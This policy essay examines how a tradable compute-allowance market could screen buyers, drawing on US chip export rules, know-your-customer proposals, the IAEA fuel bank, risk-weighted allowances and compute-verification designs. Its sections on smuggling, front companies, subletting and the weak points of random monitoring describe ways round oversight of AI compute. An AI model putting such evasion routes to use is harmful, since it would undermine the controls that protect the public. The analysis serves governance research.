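The United States already screens foreign buyers of advanced AI chips, though nobody yet screens buyers of compute allowances. The checks are run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell these chips to a company based in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. They also need one if the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is based in one of those places. BIS added the parent test to stop firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

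Firms that could not buy the chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The US government tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule comes closer than any other scheme in force to screening the buyers of compute itself. Its text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), justifies the rule by warning that a hostile state could use rented compute to train models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction or spy on other countries' networks.

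### A check under the November 2026 rule

A supplier that wants to ship 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a data centre in Norway first has to find out who will use them, so it asks the data centre about its customers. Identifying the direct customers may not be enough. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one.

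The supplier then needs to know where each customer's ultimate parent is based. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 restricted countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Macau. An Irish customer of the Norwegian centre counts as Chinese if its owner is a Singapore holding company that a Shanghai firm owns. The data centre's own checks should also identify customers that someone in a restricted country controls but does not own.

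The supplier needs a licence if the data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of compute. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do in a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s, the figure that TechCrunch reached, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which equals the allowance used as an example at the start and is about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs.

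The supplier needs a licence if the Irish subsidiary rents 900 of the 4,000 chips, which gives it access to about 14.3 million TPP, but not if it rents 700, which gives it 11.1 million. BIS now also interprets an older rule to cover any data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the compute, so renting 700 chips would require a licence in a centre that had only 1,000.

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of several places. The rule adds up compute across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as if they were one, and training a single large model across several sites would usually require such links. But a company that only wanted to run finished models, or many small experiments, could rent 7,000 chips, 700 from each of ten unconnected providers, without reaching the threshold at any of them. A compute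 market would not have this gap if the regulator counted all of a holder's compute against its allowances, wherever the chips were.

The supplier has to keep records of what the data centre told it, including whether restricted parties own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls such a refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. This is a good rule for a compute regulator to copy, because a data centre that never asks who its customers are will find it harder to buy chips.

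The one exemption covers compute used only to rank or suggest products and content, as online shops' recommendation systems do. Katten notes that a system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. The exemption is the only part of the check that depends on how the customer uses the compute.

A supplier that needs a licence may still get one. BIS will decide these applications case by case, whereas it normally refuses direct sales of advanced chips to restricted companies. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale calls the 12 million threshold notably low and expects it to affect more companies than an earlier rule would have.

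The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any further users, the number of chips and their TPP.

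### When the customer changes after the sale

Unlike most export checks, this one continues after the goods arrive, because a data centre can replace all of its customers without moving a chip. Suppose the Norwegian centre starts with only Norwegian customers and leases 900 chips to the Irish subsidiary a year later. BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, so the centre's owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this in writing. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

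BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It used to advise that selling computing time was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable. A legislature that set up a compute market could avoid this dispute by giving the regulator explicit power over the use of compute as well as the sale of chips.

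### Buyers approved in advance in the Emirates

BIS keeps a short list of approved entities for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the recipient and every end user are on the list. BIS published the list in July 2026, and the November rule keeps this exception.

Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) sets out who is on the approved list. It includes UAE government agencies and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are also approved: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Two local companies, G42 and Core42, are approved for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

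Other firms can apply too. BIS says it will consider US national security and foreign policy, as well as the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the application process "undefined", so a firm can't easily tell whether it would pass.

None of these criteria deals with how a company trains or tests its models. xAI is on the list, although the Future of Life Institute gave it an F in its summer 2026 safety index. Anthropic, which ranked first in that index, is not on the list, but it may have had no plans to use chips in the UAE, so its absence does not necessarily mean that BIS turned it down. Still, xAI's approval shows that a company can pass this kind of screening with one of the worst safety grades in the industry.

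### A national quota that rose for approved companies

An earlier American scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, came closer to a cap with screened buyers. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, a few days before leaving office. The rule combined limits by destination, volume and end user, as Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. Companies would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May.

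The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, were in the top tier and would have faced few restrictions. China and the other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier and could have expected refusal. Every other country, including Poland, India, Israel and Singapore, was in the middle tier. These countries could have imported advanced chips up to a limit, which depended on whether the buyer had special approval.

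| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All companies without approval, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One company with national approval, per country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national limit. A government that signed an agreement with the United States on export controls and security could double its limit to about 100,000 H100s.

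To become a "validated end user", a company had to show that it could secure its data centres, vet its staff and keep out customers from restricted countries. Companies based in top-tier countries could apply once for approval to build in many countries. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced AI compute in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. Companies based in middle-tier countries could seek approval for one country at a time. With that approval, a single company could eventually have received more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved companies in that country combined.

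The Diffusion Rule therefore gave buyers a strong reason to improve their security, which the November 2026 rule does not do directly. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. But it had no provision for one country to sell its unused quota to another. In a market with tradable allowances, the regulator would have needed to decide whether an approved company could buy that unused quota, and from whom.

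The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, so it was never tested. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the bureau also objected to the burden on companies and the diplomatic harm of treating friendly countries as "second-tier". Industry and allied governments had protested too. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and also removed the control on model weights.

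These objections are about cost and diplomacy, and are not evidence that the security conditions were too weak or that officials would have approved the wrong companies. They do show that a quota by nationality antagonizes the countries it limits, even when a company there could qualify for more. An international market that auctioned allowances to any qualified buyer would avoid national quotas, but states that failed to qualify might protest just as strongly.

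One American rule still combines a quantity limit with checks on buyers. In January 2026, BIS set conditions under which it would consider licences for certain chips for China. The rule in the Federal Register limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. If the maker shipped 200,000 of a chip to American customers, buyers in China and Macau could receive at most 100,000 in total. The limit rises when American demand grows. The Chinese recipient must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

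### Asking cloud companies to know their customers

All of these rules start with the sale of a chip. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed starting with the companies that rent out computing time. They wanted the US government to give cloud companies duties similar to those of banks, which must verify who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious activity. These duties would apply when a customer used enough compute to train a frontier model.

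Egan and Heim saw two advantages in controlling access to cloud computing rather than chips. A cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a government loses control of a chip once it leaves the country. A cloud company can also limit how much compute each customer gets, so the government doesn't have to choose between allowing a firm unlimited chips and allowing it none. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to change over time, since a fixed one would eventually catch ordinary businesses or miss dangerous models as training became more efficient.

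In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The November 2026 rule achieves a similar result less directly, by making the chip supplier responsible for finding out whether a foreign data centre has checked its customers. BIS can put pressure on the data centre by cutting off its supply of new chips.

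A regulator could use a know-your-customer check to learn a lot about a buyer's identity and something about the size of the buyer's training runs. It would learn little about whether the buyer tests its models properly or guards their weights, unless it added questions about those things. Cloud companies would also have a conflict of interest in judging safety, because many build competing models and all earn money from the customers they would have to report.

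### How buyers get round the checks

The simplest way to evade a check on the buyer is to have someone else make the purchase. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide what the chips were and where they were going. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the servers, in a case involving $390 million of transactions.

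Nobody knows how common chip smuggling is. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate is nearly three times the number of H100s that all unapproved buyers in a middle-tier country could have imported over three years under the Diffusion Rule. The range is wide because the think tank had to rely on scattered evidence such as press reports and online advertisements.

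A company can rent chips through an intermediary without smuggling them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An American server maker had sold the machines to an Indonesian telecoms company, which made them available to INF Tech. Each company dealt only with the next one in the chain, and the chips stayed in Indonesia. Even if a Blackwell chip counted for no more than an H100, the cluster would exceed the new threshold three times over. Under the November 2026 rule, the supplier would have to ask who the Indonesian company's customers were.

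This screening relies on answers from the companies in the chain. In a deal like this, the Indonesian company wants to sell its computing time and the server maker wants to sell its servers, so neither gains by discovering a forbidden customer. BIS gives them a reason to look by holding them responsible, but it depends on their records unless it investigates for itself, which officials have struggled to do even with large buyers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips but have not established that it did.

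Hidden ownership is harder to detect from sales records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an "Entity List" of foreign parties that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. A listed company can set up a subsidiary under another name, and for years the restrictions did not automatically apply to that subsidiary. A September 2025 rule extended them to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Within weeks, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, with the possibility of an extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Even in force, the rule would not cover a company that a listed party controlled through a smaller stake.

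Some of these tricks would be harder in a compute market. An allowance would exist only as an entry in the regulator's registry, so a holder could not resell it unseen, as a smuggler can ship a server in an unmarked crate. Front companies would still be a problem, because the registry would show only the name on the account. Subletting would be too, because a holder with a clean record could buy allowances, run the chips itself and give a banned customer the results. The regulator would need to check the customers of any holder that rented out its compute, as BIS now does, and inspect enough of them to find the ones that lied.

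### The nuclear fuel bank's published criteria

American export rules serve American interests, and BIS can change them when those interests change. An international market would need criteria that its members had agreed on in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, already applies such criteria to buyers of reactor fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. The stock has been ready for use since October 2019. It is meant to let states rely on imported fuel without fearing that suppliers will cut them off for political reasons, so they have less need for their own enrichment plants. This matters to other countries because a plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb.

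A state must meet these conditions, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in December 2010:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted its fuel supply, and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government.
- The IAEA's latest report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the board is not considering any problem with its safeguards, the inspections and accounts that guard against diversion.
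- It has an agreement in force that puts all of its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards.

The buyer pays the market price in advance and signs a supply agreement. It must use the uranium only to generate electricity, meet standards of safety and physical protection, and get the agency's consent before enriching it further, reprocessing it or passing it on. The board approved the criteria and a model agreement beforehand and left the Director General to apply them, so it does not vote on each sale.

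States can therefore check for themselves whether they qualify. India, Israel and Pakistan would fail the third condition because they have not put all of their nuclear activities under safeguards. Iran has agreed to do so, but its long-running dispute with the board over inspections would make it fail the second. Politics can have some influence on that condition, since the board's members decide which disputes to take up. The criteria are largely untested, because no state bought from the bank in its first five years.

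Of the existing schemes, the fuel bank comes closest to covering all three of the concerns about a compute buyer.

| Scheme | Safety practices | Protection against theft | Strategic aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 chip rule | No test | No test | Headquarters, ultimate parent, control |
| UAE approved list | No stated test | Record of complying with export rules | Nationality and American foreign policy |
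| AI Diffusion Rule | No general test | Security of data centres, for approved companies | Country tier and headquarters |
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Reports of high-risk training | No test | Customer's identity |
| IAEA fuel bank | Safety standards in the supply agreement | Physical protection in the supply agreement | Inspection record and limits on use |

The fuel bank also judges a state's aims by its conduct. Inspectors visit the state's plants, weigh its uranium and compare the result with its accounts. BIS asks where a company's parent is based, which is at best a rough proxy for what the company intends. A compute regulator would find it harder to follow the IAEA's example, because inspectors can measure uranium, but a data centre's chips look the same whether they are being used to design a drug or a weapon.

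Because the November 2026 rule depends on a buyer's parent company, it can treat a buyer with worse safety practices more leniently. Mistral, a French developer, ranked below Alibaba Cloud in the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral could rent any number of American chips in a Norwegian data centre without triggering the licence requirement, whereas Alibaba could trigger it by renting about 750. The ranking may not reflect a real difference in safety practices, but the rule would apply in the same way even if it did.

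Screening buyers by their ultimate parent company has a practical advantage, because the parent is usually a matter of record and changes less often than a company's safety practices. A government can reasonably ask a chip exporter to look up a customer's owners, but it would have to arrange safety audits itself.

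## Choosing between approved buyers, approved trades, risk weights and monitored use

Once a regulator has evidence about a buyer's safety practices, security and aims, it has to decide how that evidence should affect a sale. It could keep a register of approved buyers, rule on each trade separately, or make riskier holders surrender more allowances for the same compute. It could also let anyone buy, then monitor how holders use their chips.

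| Design | What the regulator must know | When it acts | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-buyer register | Whether the buyer's risk is below a limit | Before the buyer's first purchase, then at each review | Missing a change between reviews |
| Trade approval | The buyer's risk, the seller's risk and who else the sale would affect | Before each sale | Blocking or delaying useful sales |
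| Risk weights | How many times riskier one holder is than another | When holders surrender allowances | Setting a weight too low |
| Monitored use | What the chips are doing | During or after use | Missing a forbidden use of a permitted model |

### A register of approved buyers

Suppose the regulator admits only buyers with a risk per unit of 2 or less. In the invented example, A and B qualify and C doesn't, so C can't buy 20 units from A and total risk stays at 250. The regulator assesses each buyer once per review period, however often it trades.

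The same limit applies to A and B, although B is twice as risky. Each firm earns 13 a unit before paying for safeguards, and A spends 4 of that on them. If B spends 3, a unit is worth 10 to B and 9 to A, so B will buy from A. Each unit B buys gains the two firms 1 between them and adds 1 to other people's risk, so these trades just break even. A slightly looser limit would admit buyers whose purchases did more harm than good.

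A register can also block sales that would make people safer. If a fourth firm, D, had a risk per unit of 8, each unit it sold to C would reduce total risk by 3, but the sale would be blocked because C isn't on the register. The regulator can avoid this by applying the limit to everyone who holds allowances, which would exclude D as well as C.

Approval doesn't limit how much compute a buyer can hold, either. A firm with excellent safeguards could buy most of the market, which would alarm anyone who fears a coup or a strategic monopoly. A register of approved buyers therefore needs a separate ceiling on what each ultimate parent and its subsidiaries may hold in total.

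### Approval of each trade

A regulator that rules on each sale can compare the buyer with the seller, so it can let C buy from D but stop C from buying from A. It can also consider how much the buyer already holds and which other states or firms the sale would frighten. It would then be using the single veto on behalf of outsiders that Jehiel and Moldovanu's work on resale suggests.

It still needs a rule for deciding. A rule that refused any sale that raised total risk would let allowances move only from riskier holders to safer ones, so B could never buy from A, even if a unit were worth 50 to B. Montgomery's emission licences had the same problem, and the remedy that Krupnick and his co-authors proposed would work here too. The regulator would set a ceiling on total risk and approve any trade that keeps the total within it. With a ceiling of 270, B could buy 20 units from A. But that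 purchase would bring total risk up to the ceiling, and the regulator would then have to refuse any trade that added risk, even a more valuable one.

The regulator can't rank the trades by value, because only the firms know what they would gain. It also has to rule quickly, since a buyer that waits months may no longer want the allowances. One compromise is to require approval only for large purchases. The regulator would then have to add up each buyer's purchases over the year, or C could avoid approval by buying its 20 units in forty half-unit lots. A barred buyer might also take over a company that already holds allowances, so takeovers need the same approval as sales.

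### Charging riskier holders more allowances

In February 2026, Christoph proposed handling some of this through the price. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the likelihood of misuse. Their findings would help set a multiplier, or risk weight, that raises or lowers the number of allowances the developer must surrender for each unit of compute. He gives no values for the multipliers, but the invented example shows how they would work.

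If a holder with weight w values a unit of compute at v, it values an allowance at v/w. Suppose the regulator sets each firm's weight equal to its risk.

| | Value of a unit of compute | Weight | Value of an allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |

C would pay at most 2.4 for an allowance and A would want at least 9, so the harmful sale doesn't happen. C would do better to sell its own allowances to A.

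With these weights, each allowance covers one unit of risk, whoever surrenders it. If C bought 20 allowances from A, A would run 20 fewer units of compute and C only 4 more. Risk would fall by 20 at A and rise by 20 at C, leaving the total unchanged. This works like Montgomery's pollution licence, with the holder's weight in place of the effect of a chimney's smoke. Because the weight accounts for who the buyer is, the regulator can let anyone trade with anyone, as in a carbon market, but it gives up a fixed limit on compute. To cover the firms' original holdings, it would have to issue 250 allowances, enough for 250 units of compute at A but only 50 at C.

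The regulator can set C's weight much too low and still block the sale. C outbids A only if its weight is below 12/9, or about 1.33, so a weight of 2 would be enough to prevent the sale. But if C did buy a unit at that weight, it would surrender only 2 allowances for a risk of 5, and total risk could exceed the number of allowances.

C can also lower its weight to 1 by adopting A's safeguards, though a unit is then worth 9 to it instead of 12. When an allowance costs p, C gains 9 − p from each unit with the safeguards and 12 − 5p without them, so adopting them pays once p is more than 0.75. This is true even if C received its allowances free, because it could sell any it no longer needed. Liability may not give a firm with few assets enough reason to take precautions, as Shavell showed, but under risk weights C has to hand over the allowances whether or not an accident happens.

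A firm could cheat by claiming safeguards it doesn't have. Christoph would use random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. Suppose C tells the regulator that it has adopted A's safeguards but secretly keeps its old ones, saving 3 a unit. If there is a one in ten chance that an audit exposes it, the penalty has to exceed 30 a unit to deter it, which is two and a half times what a unit is worth to C. A firm with few assets might be unable to pay that, which is the judgment-proof problem again, though requiring a deposit in advance would help.

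Risk weights work best for differences that an assessor can measure and a buyer can fix, such as whether the buyer passes a security test or monitors all of its training runs. Christoph compares them with capital rules for banks, which also have to take account of how well risk can be measured, how easily the rules can be gamed and how well they can be enforced. A bank must hold more capital against riskier assets, so it gains by making its assets look safe. An AI developer would have the same reason to train its models for the evaluators' tests.

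Risk weights are a poor defence against a buyer that nobody should supply at any price. A high enough weight would in theory keep out even a terrorist group, but the regulator would have to estimate a harm that has never happened, and guessing too low could do enormous harm. Suppose the group's true risk were 1,000 a unit but the regulator gave it a weight of 5. If the group valued a unit at 60, it would pay up to 12 for an allowance and outbid A. A flat ban doesn't require the regulator to know how much the group can afford. A single weight also can't settle a dispute in which Washington puts a Chinese firm's risk at 5 and Beijing puts it at 1.

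### Watching the chips instead of the buyer

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan includes a market in which buyers face no test. The group recommends the plan rather than predicting it. It puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

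Under the plan, countries would cap their production of computing hardware and robots and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's rule for allocating the capacity: "Permits to build robots or compute are sold to the highest bidder", and buyers can trade them freely. Unlike the allowances in the invented example, which give a right to use hardware for a year, these permits give a right to build it. Growiec and colleagues think selling permits before anyone builds anything makes evasion harder than under a tax, especially if inspectors watch the zones closely.

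Companies could buy chips without passing a test, but there would be limits on how they used them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) says regulators would set a low minimum standard by banning the most obviously dangerous research practices. Companies would also have to disclose their research so that outsiders could check both the companies and the regulators.

#### Would monitoring make the buyer's identity irrelevant?

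If all the risk came from forbidden uses, monitoring wouldn't have to be perfect. In the example, C's purchase of 20 units from A gains the two firms 60 and adds 80 to other people's risk. If inspectors stopped a quarter of the dangerous work at every firm, and the firms could use those chips just as profitably for other work, the added risk would fall to 60 and the trade would break even. If inspectors stopped 90 per cent of it, the trade would add only 8 to other people's risk.

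But in the version of the example that includes theft, most of C's risk comes from its poor security. The risk from theft is 4 per unit at C and 0.4 at A. Even if monitoring removed all the risk from the firms' own use, the buyer's identity would matter almost as much as before, because moving 20 units from A to C would still add 20 × 3.6 = 72 to total risk, more than the 60 the firms gain.

Monitoring could also reduce this risk if it covered every chip on which a thief might run a stolen model. Plan A would have governments see nearly all use of compute, and it argues that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. But a thief doesn't have to keep up, and because running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, a fairly small number of hidden chips might be enough.

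#### What inspectors can check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors can already check about chips, or could soon: the amount of compute, its location and the share used to train models rather than run them. A regulator could use these facts to enforce a cap, but not a ban on particular uses.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that totals of this kind would not catch a government determined to cheat. His draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for checking individual pieces of work. Devices on the network cables would record what goes into and out of the servers. The records would stay in the data centre, and inspectors would receive only a digital fingerprint of each, which would let them detect any later change to it. Inspectors would then choose records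 at random. The owner would load these into a sealed set of computers, which would check them and report only the answer to a question both sides had agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work used an approved model.

Nobody has built this design, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes. He wants it to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It needs guards, cameras and inspections, because a cheat could otherwise rewire the devices.

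Random checks are much more likely to catch cheating that involves many pieces of work than cheating that involves only a few. Suppose inspectors examine one piece of work in every thousand and always recognise a forbidden one. A holder that runs 3,000 forbidden pieces has a 95 per cent chance of being caught, and a large training run involves far more pieces than that. A holder that uses an approved model for ten forbidden requests has a 1 per cent chance. If those ten requests are for help with a biological weapon, they may do more harm than the training run.

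Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. This violation also depends most on the holder's aims, so monitoring is weakest where knowing the buyer would help most. Monitoring can also flag honest holders, since a mismatch between a record and its fingerprint could mean that someone cheated or that a cosmic ray flipped a bit. Excusing every mismatch would let cheats claim a malfunction, but if inspectors treat every one as a violation, the agreement may collapse. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) therefore lists how certain an inspector must be among the political choices.

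Monitored use also requires that inspectors be allowed to stay. A state could buy allowances, fill its data centres, follow the rules for two years and then expel the inspectors. Plan A would deter this by leaving the United States and China each able to destroy the other's compute. In a critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blogger doubts that this would be stable. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous, and either government might use the threat in an unrelated quarrel. A regulator that is unsure of the deterrent has to consider before the sale whether the buyer is likely to expel inspectors.

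#### Who watches

Under universal monitoring, it would matter a great deal who the inspectors were. Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, argues that Plan A's designers built its monitoring to detect breaches of the plan, not to prevent governments from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the plan would let the public and foreign governments see the same things.

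That reply is more convincing about research than about customers' conversations with AI models. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan sets aside one chip in a million for consumer services that keep no record of what people type (the equivalent of 100,000 H100s out of about 100 billion). One of the plan's authors answered that the plan would still work with a much larger share. But a larger share would make it easier for a hostile buyer to hide, so a regulator that wants to protect privacy has more reason to check who is buying.

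A broader argument also supports looking at the company instead of its chips. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should oversee the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than particular models or uses. A company's weak security or internal use of unreleased models can endanger people before it sells anything. Rules that apply only to models above a fixed training-compute threshold can also go out of date as methods change. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the rules based on a company's spending on AI research, which would exempt small firms.

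Their argument favours a register or risk weights, since both involve assessing the whole organisation. But a spending threshold would suit a compute market less well than a licensing law, because a small buyer that only wanted to run a stolen model might never spend that much. The regulator could exempt small firms from a full safety audit, but it should still find out who they are.

### Withdrawing approval

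A buyer can become dangerous after buying allowances. Suppose C had a good record when it bought 20 units from A. C now holds 50 units, A holds 20 and B holds 30. The regulator then discovers that C is careless and removes it from the register. The regulator has several ways to deal with the allowances C already holds.

| What happens to C's 50 units | Total risk |
|---|---|
| C may use them but can't buy more | 330 |
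| The regulator freezes them | 80 |
| C sells them to A | 130 |
| C sells them to B | 180 |

Stopping new purchases does not reduce the present risk. Freezing the allowances removes C's risk at once but wastes the compute. A could earn 450 from the 50 units while adding only 50 to total risk, so a sale to A is better if the regulator can arrange one quickly. The regulator should freeze the allowances first so that C can't use them before they are sold.

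If C is forced to sell its allowances, the other holders will offer less because they know it has to sell, and a rival that hopes to buy cheaply has a reason to report C for minor faults. The regulator could instead auction the allowances itself and pay C the proceeds, minus any penalty. Cancelling them without payment would give C a stronger reason to hide its failures. Cancellation makes more sense for a buyer that lied to get approved.

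Expiry dates limit how long a buyer can keep using allowances after losing approval. If allowances last for one calendar year and the regulator withdraws approval in October, it has to deal with at most three more months of the buyer's compute use. If holders can save allowances for later years, as they can in many carbon schemes, a buyer can stock up while its record is good and use them after it loses approval. A regulator could allow saving but require holders to still qualify when they use the allowances.

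No rule about allowances can take back a model that C has already trained. If the cap covers running models as well as training them, C will need allowances to keep using it, and freezing them will at least make further use unlawful. The regulator can freeze C's allowances in a registry, but it also has to make sure that the chips stop, and these may be in a data centre in another country, where only the local government can enter the building or cut off the power.

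Trade approval is harder to withdraw than a place on a register. The regulator can refuse further sales, but it can't easily undo a sale once A has spent the money and C has used some of the allowances. It would therefore have to attach conditions when it approves the trade, such as a right to freeze the allowances if C's security fails an inspection.

Under risk weights, the regulator can act by degrees. C's 50 units require 250 allowances at a weight of 5. If the regulator raises the weight to 10, the same 250 allowances cover only 25 units, and C must buy more or use less. The new weight should apply only to compute C uses after the change, because C could not have planned for it.

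If a regulator monitors use but doesn't test buyers, it has no approval to withdraw. Inspectors can stop a forbidden piece of work, but the holder keeps its allowances and may try something else. If the regulator responds by barring repeat offenders from buying, it has in effect started a register, but it first reviews each buyer only after that buyer has done some harm.

### Who decides in an international market

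An international regulator could leave the vetting of firms to national governments. Belfield's proposal for an "IAEA for AI", described earlier, would have an international agency certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Under a similar rule in a compute market, firms could buy allowances only if their home state had a certificate. The agency would judge dozens of states instead of thousands of firms. Kyoto had a similar rule, which made firms stop trading if their state lost its eligibility.

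Certification works only as well as the laxest certified regulator, because careless firms can move to its jurisdiction. Christoph suggests that groups of countries recognise each other's audits, which saves developers from repeating them but creates the same weakness. A state that owns its leading developer would also be auditing itself. A certificate shows that a state can control its firms, but this does little to reassure a neighbour that fears the state itself, so an international market would still need a way to decide whether a particular state may buy.

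Published criteria, like those of the nuclear fuel bank, let every state see in advance whether it qualifies. But the states writing them may be tempted to exclude a rival. The leading AI states, for example, could require audits by a kind of government institute that only they have, and present this as a safety rule. Criteria also go out of date, and states that already qualify have little reason to renegotiate them. Someone must still decide whether a buyer meets the criteria, and that decision can be political.

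A vote is more flexible, because members can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when they wrote the rules. But members can trade their votes for favours elsewhere, and a bloc can shut out a commercial competitor by calling it dangerous. A powerful state that loses an important vote may leave the agreement and withdraw its chips.

Plan A partly avoids this problem by settling disagreements by bargaining power. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators are willing to allow the work, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In general, a practice becomes illegal everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

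*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements largely to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. The authors reply that they debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, and that even their loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be a fair answer for research bans, which might come up only every year or so, but it is weaker for a market, because any large sale could lead to a dispute and two presidents can't negotiate over each one.

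Giving each state a veto would protect states that a sale might harm. But if each state independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a given sale, the sale would go through 60 per cent of the time with ten members and only 21 per cent of the time with thirty. States would also have an incentive to invent or exaggerate concerns, because they could demand money or a political concession from the buyer in return for not objecting. The firms in Jehiel and Moldovanu's model also have vetoes when the good ends up with its best owner, but there the payments compensate firms that a sale would really hurt.

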